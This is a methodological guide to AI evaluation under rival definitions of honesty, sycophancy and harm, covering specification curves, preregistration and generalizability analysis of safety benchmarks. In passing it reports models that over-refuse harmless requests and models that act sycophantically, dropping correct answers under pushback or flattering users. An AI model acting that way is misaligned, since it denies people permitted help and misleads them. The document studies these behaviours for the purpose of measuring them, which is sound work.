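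Two other instruments from 2026 focus on the user's capacity. *When AI helps too much* (Badawi and Dolatabadi, 2026) describes the Cognitive Atrophy Bench, which tests whether a model supports people's own thinking in conversations about mental health. It draws on 1,576 real counselling conversations and contains 42,230 responses from five language models. Clinical experts and graduate-level reviewers rated the responses on attributes such as how directive they were and whether they asked open questions. As conversations grew longer, the models gave more directions and asked fewer open questions, a change that a test scoring only the first reply would miss.

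MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* covers ten models and 48,540 simulated conversations, and scores desired behaviours separately from harmful ones. On agency and purpose, models showed the desired behaviour in 56.0% of tests and avoided the harmful behaviour in 43.9%. On learning and skill development, the figures were 45.9% and 16.3%. In one conversation, a model gave a balanced way to think about a job offer, but told the user to turn it down when they pressed for a definite answer.

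All of these simulated users deliberately push the models, so the pass rates do not describe ordinary use. MIT Media Lab also warns that passing a test of support for agency does not show that users become more autonomous. An evaluator who has only transcripts should therefore write the capacity definition as a rule about the model's behavior, such as "the model asks for the user's own reasons before recommending a choice". Testing whether people keep their ability to decide would require following them over time.

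## Deciding which definitions to include

An evaluator's choice of definitions can change a model's overall score even when the model stays the same. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores for accuracy (86.46%) and honesty (68.99%) average to 77.7%. If an evaluator adds two accuracy tests that differ from the first only in wording and give the same score, the average rises to 82.1%.

AI has made this problem worse, because a language model can draft fifty definitions of honesty in a few minutes, with a judge's instructions for each. *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* (Del Giudice and Gangestad, 2021) shows with simple arithmetic how quickly specifications with a weak option outnumber those without one. Five choices with two options each produce 32 specifications. If one option is better justified in each choice, only one specification, about 3% of the total, uses the better option throughout.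 With three options per choice, the share falls to 0.4%. The median of all the results would then mostly reflect specifications that nobody should have run.

### Equivalent, better or uncertain

The psychologists Del Giudice and Gangestad want researchers to compare the options for each choice before running anything. Researchers should ask whether the options measure the construct equally well, estimate the same quantity, and do so with similar precision. The answers lead to three cases: equivalent (E), not equivalent (N) and uncertain (U). The table applies these cases to honesty and refusals. N has two rows because options can differ in quality or in the question they answer.

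| Case | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| E: no reason to expect different results | Two paraphrases of a judge's instructions | Run both and pool the results |
| N: one option is a better measure of the same thing | Detecting refusals by keyword, or with a judge that reads the whole reply | Keep the better option |
| N: the options answer different questions | "Is the statement accurate?" and "Does the model say what it believes?" | Analyse them separately and do not pool them |
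| U: the options may well differ, but nobody knows which is better | Inferring a model's belief from its neutral answers, or from its chain of thought | Run them separately and call the analysis exploratory |

Two paraphrases count as equivalent because nobody could say in advance which is better. The evaluator should still compare their results, since rewording a judge's instructions can change scores substantially. If the gap is large, the evaluator should check for wording that changed the rule before pooling the results.

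A keyword match searches each reply for phrases such as "I can't help with that". It misses a model that declines by changing the subject, and it counts a reply that apologizes and then answers in full as a refusal. A competent judge that reads the whole reply avoids both errors, so the keyword match is worse. The evaluator should confirm this by labelling a sample of replies by hand, because *HarmMetric Eval* found that newer methods do not always perform better.

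Del Giudice and Gangestad allow checks like this even after data collection, as long as the researcher does not use the result of interest to choose between measures. For example, an evaluator may drop a judge for disagreeing with human labels, but not because of which model it ranks first.

They tested their approach on simulated records for 300 imaginary people, in which they set the direct effect of inflammation on depression at 0.20 in standardized units. First they combined 19 ways of measuring inflammation, 16 sets of control variables and four rules for handling extreme values, which made 1,216 specifications. The median effect was 0.01, so a reader would have concluded that inflammation had almost no effect on depression.

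The researchers then sorted the options into the three cases, which left two sets of six specifications. One set controlled for fatigue and the other did not, because the researchers were uncertain whether to control for it. Without the control, the estimated effects ran from 0.14 to 0.16, close to the true value once we allow for imperfect measurement. With it, they ran from −0.04 to 0.01. The researchers could not determine which set was right by sorting the options, but they could see that the answer depended on whether they controlled for fatigue. They designed this study as an illustration, so the results of a real study might not divide so clearly.

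### Defensible definitions and equivalent instruments

*Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), a guide to multiverse analysis for several disciplines, distinguishes defensible options from equivalent ones. An option is defensible if a researcher could justify it to peer reviewers as the only one used. Two options are equivalent if they are interchangeable for a stated purpose, and defensible options are not always equivalent.

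Their example is a task in which people have to detect something. A researcher can score it by the proportion of correct responses or by

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. In a safety test, we could call it a hit when a model refuses a harmful request and a false alarm when it refuses a harmless one. Here are two invented models, tested on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests:

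| Model | Refuses harmful requests | Refuses harmless requests | Proportion correct | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 40% | 79.5% | 2.58 |
| B | 85% | 15% | 85.0% | 2.07 |

Model B handles more requests correctly, but model A has the higher d′, which measures how well a model tells the two kinds of request apart, regardless of how readily it refuses. Model A tells them apart better but refuses too readily. Both scores are defensible, and averaging them would make no sense.

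According to Short and colleagues, researchers can include every defensible option if they want to know whether a finding holds across the methods used in their field, but should include only equivalent options if they want a robust measure of one construct. An evaluation under rival definitions needs both standards. The definitions only have to be defensible, since they are supposed to disagree. Within each definition, the prompts and judges whose results the evaluator pools should be equivalent.

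Some researchers object to the word "equivalent" because any change in method changes the data at least slightly. Others would treat equivalence as a matter of degree. An evaluator can avoid most of this dispute by setting a threshold in advance. For example, two judges could count as interchangeable if their scores differ by less than two percentage points for every model, though they might differ by more on other prompts.

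For the definitions themselves, these standards suggest four questions:

- Would an informed person defend this as the only definition for the decision at hand?
- Can two people use the written entry to label the same transcripts alike?
- Can an available instrument measure it well enough, by a standard set in advance?
- Does it ever give a different verdict from a definition already on the list?

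If the answer to the last question is no, the candidate is a paraphrase and belongs with the other definition's instruments. If only the answer to the third question is no, the definition should stay on the list, marked as unmeasured, because leaving it off would suggest that nobody thought it mattered. Many evaluators will have to do this with the impression definition of honesty, since existing benchmarks rarely test for misleading framing.

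### What experts count as sycophancy

A survey can help show whether informed people would defend a definition. Ye and colleagues surveyed 106 experts, each of whom had written at least one paper on sycophancy or a related subject. The experts rated 24 behaviours, drawn from research papers on sycophancy, from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Nearly all of them called sycophancy a significant problem, but they disagreed about what it includes.

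| Behaviour | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Changes a correct position to an incorrect one after the user pushes back | 2.13 |
| Reflects the user's stance even when it conflicts with ethical judgement | 1.76 |
| Selects information that supports the user's opinion | 1.75 |
| Praises the user without justification | 1.74 |
| Leaves out feedback that could hurt the user's feelings | 0.39 |
| Uses deferential language | 0.21 |
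| Expresses excitement about engaging with the user | −0.16 |
| Mirrors the user's communication style | −0.27 |
| Gives simpler responses to users who appear less educated | −0.56 |
| Has a generally positive tone | −0.64 |

The experts counted siding with a user's opinions as sycophancy whether the model did it openly or subtly. When a behaviour concerned the user personally, they mostly counted only the open forms, such as flattery. The average rating for these personal behaviours was 1.15 when they were open and 0.14 when they were subtle. This pattern is somewhat fragile, since it was no longer statistically significant when Ye and colleagues recoded all negative ratings as zero (p = 0.108).

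A survey like this can establish how a field uses a word. An evaluator will have trouble calling a result a sycophancy score if it doesn't count abandoning correct answers under pressure, but few people will object if it ignores a cheerful tone. Behaviours with average ratings near zero need more care, because respondents may disagree about them. Ratings for withholding hurtful feedback averaged 0.39 with a standard deviation of 1.67, so many respondents were well above or below the middle of the scale. If a sizeable minority would defend counting a behaviour, the evaluator has a reason to run a separate evaluation under a definition that includes it.

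The survey cannot show that a behaviour harms anyone or that the experts' usage is right. Its results also depend on who answered. Of the 106 respondents, 84% worked in academia and 68% in the United States. Forty-seven had written papers in the review that supplied the behaviours, so respondents were partly rating their own definitions. The 21 respondents who worked on philosophy, ethics or other conceptual questions gave ratings about 0.35 points higher than the rest, although Ye and colleagues treat that comparison as exploratory.

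Lawmakers may use another definition. Ye and colleagues quote a California bill, SB 1119, under which "excessively sycophantic" behaviour is likely to "subvert or impair the user's autonomy, decision making, or choice". The bill defines sycophancy by its effect on the user, whereas the survey's items mostly describe features of a response. An evaluator advising a company on that bill would need a definition that a survey of researchers might never produce.

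### Who else should have a say

Technical experts also disagree about what they are measuring, even for tasks that sound much less contentious than honesty. Subramonian, Yuan and colleagues (*It Takes Two to Tango*, 2023) asked 46 people who work on language technology how clearly and consistently their field defines eight common tasks. On a scale from 1 to 6, machine translation had the highest average, 5.26. Sentiment analysis, which labels a text as positive or negative, averaged 4.28. Natural language inference, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, averaged 3.93. Respondents differed widely in their ratings of these last two tasks, giving scores from 2 to 6.

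Respondents also tended to have a higher opinion of a task's benchmarks when they considered the task well defined. Subramonian and colleagues offer two explanations. Critics may dislike a benchmark because they understand the task differently from its designers, or respondents' opinions of the task may have influenced their opinions of its benchmarks. The survey results cannot separate these explanations because respondents reported how clear the definitions were, but not how they defined the tasks themselves. An evaluator collecting opinions about honesty should ask people how they define it, and should ask critics of a test whether they object to its rule or to how the test applies that rule.

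People outside the field can answer these questions too. *Validating and Refining Measurements for Generative AI Evaluation Via Stakeholder Engagement* (Nguyen, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues, 2026) reports on six workshops that tested an existing definition of "erasure" with 23 members of the public. Under that definition, erasure is speech that disempowers social groups by treating them as more alike than they are, and so reinforces a harmful hierarchy. The definition came with 12 patterns, such as denying that a group exists or minimizing its suffering.

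Participants first described their own experiences, without hearing the word "erasure", and then proposed definitions and examples. They labelled prepared statements as erasure, as harmful in some other way, or as harmless. They saw the researchers' definition only after this labelling, and they criticized it before discussing longer scenarios.

They largely agreed with the definition but found places where its boundary was unclear. They thought limiting an event to women was exclusion without erasure, but telling trans women to make their own spaces was erasure because it implied that they were not women. Several also described people taking credit for another culture's work, which none of the 12 patterns covered. One participant said that a model's assumption about couples in a love story would become erasure if the model repeated it across a hundred prompts. An instrument that scores one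 response at a time could not detect this repetition.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend at least three of these activities: collecting experiences, labelling examples and criticizing the proposed definition. They advise withholding the definition at first, because seeing it early can narrow what people say. They also advise asking directly what is missing, because people shown a definition tend to say it looks reasonable. When the value is honesty, an evaluator could begin with a transcript in which a booking assistant mentions a hotel's pool but not that the pool is closed, and ask travellers what, if anything, the assistant did wrong.

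This evidence covers one concept and comes from one city, New York, and the participants leaned politically liberal. The researchers did not build a test, so we do not know whether the workshops would have improved its scores. They treated the participants as advisers rather than giving them the final decision, which seems a reasonable model for admitting definitions. Someone affected by a decision can show that a definition has defenders or that one is missing from the list, but a vote among 23 people is a poor reason to remove a definition.

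### One definition or several

Some people will think that evaluators should instead argue for the best definition and use only that one. A buyer has to choose one model, and a single measure makes it easier to track progress from year to year. Evaluators may also keep several definitions to avoid an argument that one side would win. By Del Giudice and Gangestad's reasoning, an evaluator who can show that one definition suits the decision better than the others should use it, because adding inferior options only obscures the answer.

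Including several definitions makes sense because the best one often depends on who will use the scores. A hospital worried about patients acting on false information has good reason to define honesty mainly as saying what is true. A laboratory studying deception has equally good reason to define it mainly as saying what the model believes. An evaluator who works only for the hospital can choose the first definition and explain why. But an evaluator who publishes scores for both cannot justify a single choice to all readers, and making one anyway would present a value judgement as a technical decision.

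The disagreement is therefore about whether the reasons for preferring a definition hold for everyone who will rely on the score. Statistical results cannot settle this. Short and colleagues warn against ranking methods by the size of the effect they find, because a biased measure can produce a large effect. Similarly, the definition of honesty that separates models most widely is not necessarily the best one.

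A more radical objection is that when measures of a value disagree, there may be no single value to measure. Philosophers have made this argument about biodiversity. *Biodiversity Skepticism and Measurement Practices*, forthcoming in *Biology & Philosophy*, gives an example of measures moving in opposite directions. One global index, based on counts of monitored animals, fell by about 28% between 1970 and 2008, while other studies found that the number of species in local plots rose by 7.6% per decade.

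Sceptics conclude from such conflicts that the general concept isn't useful to science as it stands. Some would drop it and study its components separately. Others would let one component stand for the whole, such as the number of species for biodiversity. Still others would revise the concept to fit the best current theory, for example by defining biodiversity as the variety of evolutionary lineages. An evaluator could likewise drop the word "honesty" and report accuracy and consistency with belief separately, let one of those scores stand for honesty, or redefine honesty.

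The paper replies that the sceptics' inference depends on two unstated premises, that a good measurement simply reflects something already there and that definitions influence measurements but not the reverse. The paper argues that both fit poorly with how science works. Scientists often use different measures of one thing for different purposes, and measuring can change how they define it. A likely example comes from language technology, where Subramonian and colleagues suggest that SQuAD, a popular benchmark, changed what researchers meant by "question answering" from an open-ended search for information to comprehension of a given passage.

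The reply shows that a concept is not necessarily useless just because its measures disagree. It does not establish that biodiversity is a useful concept, and the paper does not claim that it does. For evaluators, dropping the word "honesty" or keeping several definitions of it makes little practical difference, because either way they would publish separate scores under separate names. Keeping the word makes sense when a law, contract or company policy requires an "honest" model, since readers then need to know which scores are relevant to that requirement.

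### Registering the list in advance

If measuring can change a definition, evaluators need a way to learn from results without adjusting the list to suit them. They can do this by registering the list, which means depositing a dated copy that they cannot later alter unnoticed. Short and colleagues recommend registering the reasons as well as the choices. Without registration, a researcher can drop unfavourable specifications after seeing the results, which is a form of selective reporting. The work should go in this order:

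1. Collect candidate definitions from published tests, experts and people whom the decision affects. Add any that a language model suggests, and judge them by the same rules.
2. Write an entry for each candidate and put the four admission questions to it.
3. Record a reason for every exclusion.
4. For each admitted definition, sort the possible instruments into equivalent, worse and uncertain, and state any thresholds.
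5. Register the list, the exclusions, the sorting and the planned analysis before seeing any results.
6. Keep the registered version when reporting, and label later changes as exploratory.

Part of a register for an honesty evaluation might look like this:

| Candidate | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The statement is true | Include | Users may act on false statements |
| The statement matches the model's belief | Include, scored separately | It answers a different question from accuracy |
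| The response creates no false impression | List as unmeasured | No available judge met the agreement threshold on trial transcripts |
| The statement is "factually correct" | Merge with the first definition | It gave the same verdict on every trial transcript |
| The response sounds sincere | Exclude | Nobody consulted would defend it as the only definition |

The trial transcripts should come from models outside the comparison, so the evaluator can check entries and judges without learning which model is ahead. Short and colleagues also describe SMART, an application that guides researchers through these decisions and records them.

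Registration cannot guarantee a fair list. Short and colleagues point out that researchers can favour the specifications they expect to give the result they want, even before computing anything. This risk is particularly relevant to AI models because so many scores are already public. Someone who has read the published MASK results can guess which models will score well under a belief-based definition. Evaluators should therefore record in the register which relevant results they had already seen, and a person with no stake in any of the models should review the exclusions before testing starts.

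## Running the evaluation across every combination of choices

After registering the definitions, the evaluator tests every model under each one, using every combination of prompt, response format and judge. The evaluator can then separate the effect of the definition from the effects of these technical choices.

### Laying out the grid

The definitions go on one axis, and each technical choice gets its own axis. Here is a grid for an honesty evaluation:

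| Axis | Options | What a new option requires |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Truth, belief, ignorance | New labels, and sometimes new test situations |
| Prompt wording | Three paraphrases of each question | New responses |
| Response format | Multiple choice, open-ended | New responses |
| Judge | Two language models | New labels |
| Scoring rule | Count unreadable answers as failures, or leave them out | New arithmetic |

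This gives 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 72 specifications for each model.

A large disagreement between technical options suggests a flaw in the measurement, while a disagreement between definitions is a result to report. Some choices that look technical are part of the definition. For example, whether a refusal counts as dishonest is part of how honesty is defined, so the evaluator records it in the definition's entry and not on the scoring axis.

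The options also need to vary independently. If an evaluator tests truth with multiple-choice questions and belief with open-ended ones, nobody can tell whether the definition or the format caused a difference in scores. The same problem arises when a program reads the letter of each multiple-choice answer while a judge reads the open-ended answers, because the format and the scoring method change together. Having the judge label both formats avoids this.

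Some combinations will be impossible. For example, a multiple-choice question without an "I don't know" option cannot test the ignorance definition. The evaluator should list these combinations as empty in the register so that nobody mistakes them for dropped results.

### Counting the cost

Suppose the evaluator has four models and 500 questions that put some pressure on a model to answer falsely. Only the prompt wording and the response format change the model's input, so the evaluator needs 4 × 500 × 3 × 2 = 12,000 responses. Generating new responses for each of the 72 specifications would take 144,000.

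The two judges then label the stored responses under each of the three definitions, producing 12,000 × 3 × 2 = 72,000 labels. Changing the scoring rule costs nothing. The belief definition also requires neutral answers for comparison. Collecting five per question from each model adds 10,000 responses. At invented prices of 2 cents per response and half a cent per label, the responses cost $440 and the labels cost $360, for a total of $800.

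Reusing the same responses for every definition also means that random differences between runs cannot explain why the scores differ. But one response per question does not show how much a model varies from run to run. The evaluator can measure this by repeating a small part of the grid, such as 50 questions ten times each. Asking a judge about one definition at a time costs more than using a combined prompt, but it is safer because in a combined prompt the judge's answer on one definition may influence its answer on the next.

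A larger grid can be too big to run in full. Six technical choices with four options each make 4,096 combinations for each definition. In that case, the evaluator should keep every definition and every model, and draw a random sample of the technical combinations. The sample should be the same for all definitions and models, so that the comparisons are fair, and should include each option about equally often.

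Changing one choice at a time from a standard version takes even fewer runs, but it misses effects that appear only when choices are combined, such as a judge that is strict only with open-ended answers.

A moderate sample of specifications describes the full grid reasonably well. If model A beats model B in 48 of 60 sampled specifications, the best estimate is that A wins in 80% of the full grid, with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 60), or about 5 percentage points. The evaluator could also use fewer questions in each cell, but every score would then be less precise. The standard error of a 70% score is about 2 points with 500 questions and 4.6 points with 100.

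### Reading a specification curve

The following invented honesty scores come from a much smaller grid of three models, three definitions and two judges. Each cell gives judge 1's score, then judge 2's.

| Model | Truth | Belief | Ignorance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 93, 87 | 67, 69 | 72, 68 | 76 |
| B | 77, 79 | 77, 71 | 59, 57 | 70 |
| C | 69, 75 | 69, 67 | 51, 53 | 64 |
| Average | 80 | 70 | 60 | 70 |

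To compare A with B, the evaluator subtracts B's score from A's in each specification and sorts the results. A published curve would plot these differences with their confidence intervals, but a table is enough for six specifications:

| A minus B | Definition | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | Belief | 1 |
| −2 | Belief | 2 |
| +8 | Truth | 2 |
| +11 | Ignorance | 2 |
| +13 | Ignorance | 1 |
| +16 | Truth | 1 |

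The sign of the gap depends only on the definition. B leads under the belief definition, and A leads under the other two. The gap is wider with judge 1 than with judge 2 under all three definitions. The −2 gap could easily be chance, since with 500 questions the 95% interval for a difference between two such scores extends about 6 points each way.

In real specification curves, the sign of the result often depends on a combination of choices. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI agents produced 4,392 specifications for one question about immigration and support for welfare, and no single choice fully separated the positive results from the negative ones.

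A wins four of the six specifications, but that count depends on what the evaluator put in the grid, so it doesn't show that A is probably more honest. In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman warn against this "illusion of probability", a term they take from earlier work on how researchers display such analyses. Adding a second belief-based definition that also favours B would change the count to four out of eight, although neither model would have changed. The median difference of 9.5 points also depends on the grid, and it hides B's lead under the belief-based definition.

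Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson proposed a joint test for the whole curve in *Specification Curve Analysis* (2020). A joint test is necessary because specifications that share the same responses are not independent pieces of evidence. The test compares the observed curve with the curves that would arise if there were no effect. It can be adapted to two models as follows:

1. Calculate a summary of the observed curve, such as the median difference between A and B.
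2. For each question, toss a coin. On heads, swap A's and B's results for that question in every specification.
3. Recalculate the whole curve and its median.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times. The p-value is the share of shuffled medians at least as far from zero as the observed one.

Swapping a question's results in every specification at once preserves the connections between specifications. Evaluators can also use a summary other than the median, such as the number of specifications with a significant result in the expected direction.

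A low p-value means that the two models probably differ somewhere in the grid, not that A is better under every definition. The test can also miss a large difference, because the median may be close to zero when A wins clearly under one definition and loses clearly under another. Rohrer and colleagues warn more generally that the hypothesis behind the p-value may not be the one researchers have in mind. With rival definitions, running the test separately within each one makes more sense.

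### Splitting the variation

A curve compares two models at a time. To summarize the whole grid, the evaluator can split the variation in the scores into four parts:

- Model: some models score higher than others on average.
- Definition: some definitions are harder to satisfy than others.
- Model by definition: a model does better or worse under a particular definition than the two averages would predict.
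- Residual: everything else, including the judge and chance.

The calculation uses sums of squares. In the invented table, the models' averages of 76, 70 and 64 differ from the overall average by 6, 0 and −6. Squaring these gives 36 + 0 + 36 = 72, and multiplying by the six scores for each model gives 432. The same steps for the definitions give 1,200. For the residual, we subtract each cell's average from its two scores, square the differences and add them up, which gives 72. The squared differences between all 18 scores and the overall average add up to 1,992. Subtracting 432, 1,200 and 72 from this total leaves 288 for the model-by-definition part.

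| Source | Sum of squares | Share | Degrees of freedom | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 432 | 21.7% | 2 | 216 |
| Definition | 1,200 | 60.2% | 2 | 600 |
| Model by definition | 288 | 14.5% | 4 | 72 |
| Residual | 72 | 3.6% | 9 | 8 |

The mean square is the sum of squares divided by the degrees of freedom, the number of independent comparisons behind it.

The definition share is the largest, but it doesn't affect the ranking. A strict definition that lowers every model's score by 20 points leaves the models in the same order. Rankings change because of the model-by-definition share, so the evaluator should compare it with the model share.

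The generalizability coefficient, G, turns this comparison into a number between 0 and 1. It estimates how far the differences between the models' average scores would carry over to new definitions and judges of the same kind. For *d* definitions and *j* judges,

G = Vm ÷ (Vm + Vmd ÷ *d* + Vr ÷ (*d* × *j*)),

where Vm, Vmd and Vr are the variances for model, model by definition and residual. We can estimate them from the mean squares:

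- Vr = 8
- Vmd = (72 − 8) ÷ 2 = 32, because each cell has two scores
- Vm = (216 − 72) ÷ 6 = 24, because each model has six scores

So G = 24 ÷ (24 + 32 ÷ 3 + 8 ÷ 6) = 24 ÷ 36 = 0.67. Using ten judges instead of two would raise G only to 0.69, because the judges already agree fairly well. Using twelve definitions with two judges would raise it to 0.89.

This version of G treats the three definitions as a random sample from a larger pool. Evaluators who chose three definitions deliberately may care only about those three. The model-by-definition part then counts as real information about the models instead of error, and the coefficient becomes (24 + 32 ÷ 3) ÷ 36 = 0.96. The average over these three definitions is therefore very reliable, but a much weaker guide to honesty under definitions the evaluators left out. A report that gives G should state which version it uses.

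The estimate of Vm can be negative when the models differ little on average. Analysts usually replace it with zero, which makes G zero as well.

### Six models on four safety benchmarks

David Gringras of Harvard University applied these methods to real models in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, a preregistered study. Gringras wanted to know whether safety scores still hold when a model runs inside a scaffold, which is software that adds steps around the model. Six leading models from February 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, each faced 2,617 test cases in four ways:

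- directly, with no scaffold
- with ReAct, a loop in which the model reasons and can use simple tools
- with a second copy of the model criticizing the first answer
- with map-reduce, which splits a question into parts, answers them in separate calls and merges the answers.

This produced 6 × 4 × 2,617 = 62,808 responses. Gringras excluded 2,696, mostly because a provider had supplied the wrong version of Gemini, and analysed the other 60,112.

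The test cases came from four benchmarks. BBQ measures social bias, and TruthfulQA measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods. XSTest and OR-Bench, combined into one benchmark, check whether a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. The fourth measures sycophancy. These are four different properties, so the study gives better evidence about technical choices and overall safety scores than about rival definitions of one value.

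In a separate experiment, five of the models answered 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form.

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (share of answers that resist it) | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

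The format also changed which model came first. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 beat Opus 4.6 by 57.1% to 42.1% in multiple choice, but Opus won by 75.0% to 60.0% in open-ended form.

A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones, so these gaps combine the effects of format and scoring. A judge that was lenient about everything would probably have raised the two knowledge scores too, but those scores didn't rise. This is only partial evidence against general leniency, because each benchmark had its own judging instructions and the test of facts about AI had just ten questions.

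The scaffolds mattered less on average. ReAct and the critic each lowered the overall safety rate by 0.8 points, while map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, from 75.9% to 68.6%. Gringras checked the map-reduce result with a curve of the study's 18 main specifications. In all 18, map-reduce reduced the odds of a safe response to between 0.51 and 0.73 times the odds without a scaffold.

This very consistent curve does not show that map-reduce makes models behave less safely. The scaffold usually removed the answer options before passing the parts of a question to separate calls. When Gringras put the options back for 200 of the questions, four of the five models recovered between 40% and 91% of their losses, while Llama 4 recovered nothing. All 18 specifications shared this problem, so their agreement could not reveal it.

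Gringras found a similar problem in a side test of commercial agent software. The program that extracted answers sometimes counted the pronoun "I" as a choice of option I, which produced a 48-point gap between two products. Correcting the error reduced the gap to 15 points. Gringras found the error, which was not visible in the specification curve, by reading the raw responses. Evaluators should read a sample of transcripts from each part of the grid before they trust its summaries.

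Splitting the variation gave these results:

| Source | Share of variation |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 15.1% |
| Model by benchmark | 1.9% |
| Model | 1.5% |
| Scaffold by benchmark | 1.5% |
| Model by scaffold | 0.5% |
| Scaffold | 0.5% |
| Residual | 77.6% |

The residual is large because each observation is a single response, scored as safe or unsafe, and individual test cases vary widely. The 15.1% for benchmarks mainly reflects that some are harder than others. The more important result for rankings is that the model-by-benchmark share is larger than the model share, so average safety is a poor guide to which model is safer on a given benchmark.

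Small average effects can also hide large effects on individual models. Map-reduce changed the average sycophancy score by only 0.4 points, but Opus 4.6's score fell by 16.8 points and Llama 4's rose by 18.8.

For the average across benchmarks and scaffolds, G was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. At the low end, a model's overall safety score would not predict how it would compare with other models on new benchmarks, while at the high end it would predict this well. The interval is this wide mainly because the calculation used only five models, after Gemini was excluded for lack of valid sycophancy data. The study therefore gives no good evidence that an overall score is either reliable or useless.

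Gringras drew a stronger conclusion in an earlier version of the study, a February 2026 post titled *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*. The post reported that benchmarks explained 19.3% of the variation and scaffolds 0.4%, and that G was 0.000, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.752. It called separate reporting for these benchmarks "a mathematical necessity". Even those figures did not support the claim, because the interval included values at which an overall score would be fairly reliable. The revised paper concludes only that the data cannot settle the question. Excluding about 4% of the responses, which also removed one model from this calculation, raised the estimate of G from 0.00 to 0.25. The BBQ format gap also shrank between versions, from 16.2 points to 4.8.

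Another limitation is that Gringras built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. Without Opus, the map-reduce loss was 5.6 points instead of 7.3. An independent team using different software would provide a better check.

### Twelve wordings of one definition of harm

Before attributing a gap to the definitions, an evaluator needs to know how large a gap can arise when the definition stays the same. Xinran Zhang of the University of California, Berkeley, measured this for harmfulness in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*. Six models each responded once to 400 requests from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged the stored responses under each of 12 sets of instructions, producing 28,812 judgements.

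All 12 judge prompts used the same definition, under which a response is harmful if it gives specific, actionable information that enables the harmful behaviour. Zhang planned two differences between them. Half required the judge to assess each claim separately, and half required a single overall verdict. Within each half, some gave the judge an expert persona and others used neutral language. Zhang wrote three paraphrases of each of the four resulting types.

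The share of DeepSeek V3's responses that the judge called harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, a swing of 24.2 points. Paraphrasing alone could change that share by 20.1 points. GPT-4.1's share changed by only 2.1 points, and the average swing across the six models was 13.4. Because a swing is the difference between the highest and lowest results, it tends to grow as researchers try more wordings and will usually exceed the difference in results between two wordings chosen at random.

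The ranking was more stable than the rates, partly because the third paraphrase of each type was usually the strictest for most of the models. A judge that is stricter with every model leaves their order mostly intact. Close comparisons were less stable. When Zhang repeatedly resampled the requests, the order of GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 depended on the wording in 83.6% of the samples.

The average rate across the six models moved by about 12 points, from 5.7% to 17.6%. Most of that movement came from copyright requests, where the rate swung by 39.6 points. These requests make up a quarter of the benchmark, so their swing alone could move the overall rate by about 10 points. The next largest swing was 5.4 points, for misinformation, and the rate for harassment did not change.

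This pattern probably reflects a gap in the definition as well as noise. "Actionable information" is a natural test for instructions on making a weapon, but it is unclear how it applies to a paraphrased song lyric. When one category is much more sensitive to wording than the others, the evaluator should add a rule for that category to the definition's entry.

When Zhang divided the 12 sets of instructions among three judge models, the rankings agreed less, with average Kendall's tau falling from 0.89 to 0.74. However, each judge received different instructions, so this result cannot separate the effect of the judge from the effect of the wording.

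The study has no human labels, so we do not know which wording was most accurate. The paper also reports GLM-5's swing inconsistently, as 6.4 points in an appendix and 18.6 in the main results. The individual rates it lists support the larger figure.

Zhang's 12 wordings all share one definition, so the results measure technical noise, not disagreement between rival definitions. But if an evaluator tests two definitions of harmlessness with one set of instructions each and finds a gap of 15 points, the wording could account for all of it. With three or more paraphrases of each definition, the evaluator can check whether the gap between definitions is larger than the spread within each one.

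### Simulated respondents and automated analysts

In *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, Crainic, Yee and Koh used specification curves to study language models standing in for people. They had six models answer three questions from a 2024 survey of American voters while playing supporters of different parties. Their grid of models, personas, question framings and other choices had 2,592 cells, and they analysed 600 specifications. The expected difference between parties appeared in 95% of specifications for two questions and 83% for the third. On gun control, question framing explained 16.0% of the variation and the choice of model 6.5%, but the model mattered most on the other two questions. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that the technical choice that matters most for one value will matter most for another.

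AI agents can also design the specifications themselves. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, gave agents three datasets, each with a hypothesis and a precise quantity to estimate. The agents completed 4,946 analyses, and an AI auditor accepted 3,303 of them. Their conclusions varied widely, partly because of the instructions. Agents told the hypothesis was implausible supported it less often than agents told to search hard for supporting evidence, by 34 to 66 percentage points depending on the dataset.

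An evaluator could use agents similarly, giving several of them the same definition and asking each to build a test. If the tests give different results, the entry for that definition may need more detail. The instructions to the agents are also a choice that can influence the result, so the evaluator should publish them.

Human analysts disagree too. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026) reports 504 new analyses of 100 published studies. About 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect. Only 34% came very close to the original effect size. Asking several people to analyse the same data takes more organization than running a grid, but it shows which choices experts make and avoids the huge number of combinations.

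### What the grid is for

Rohrer and colleagues argue that researchers often run a multiverse analysis without being clear about its purpose. They describe three uses: criticizing a study by showing that other reasonable choices would have changed its result, trying to persuade readers that a finding is robust, and trying to answer a research question when nobody knows the best method.

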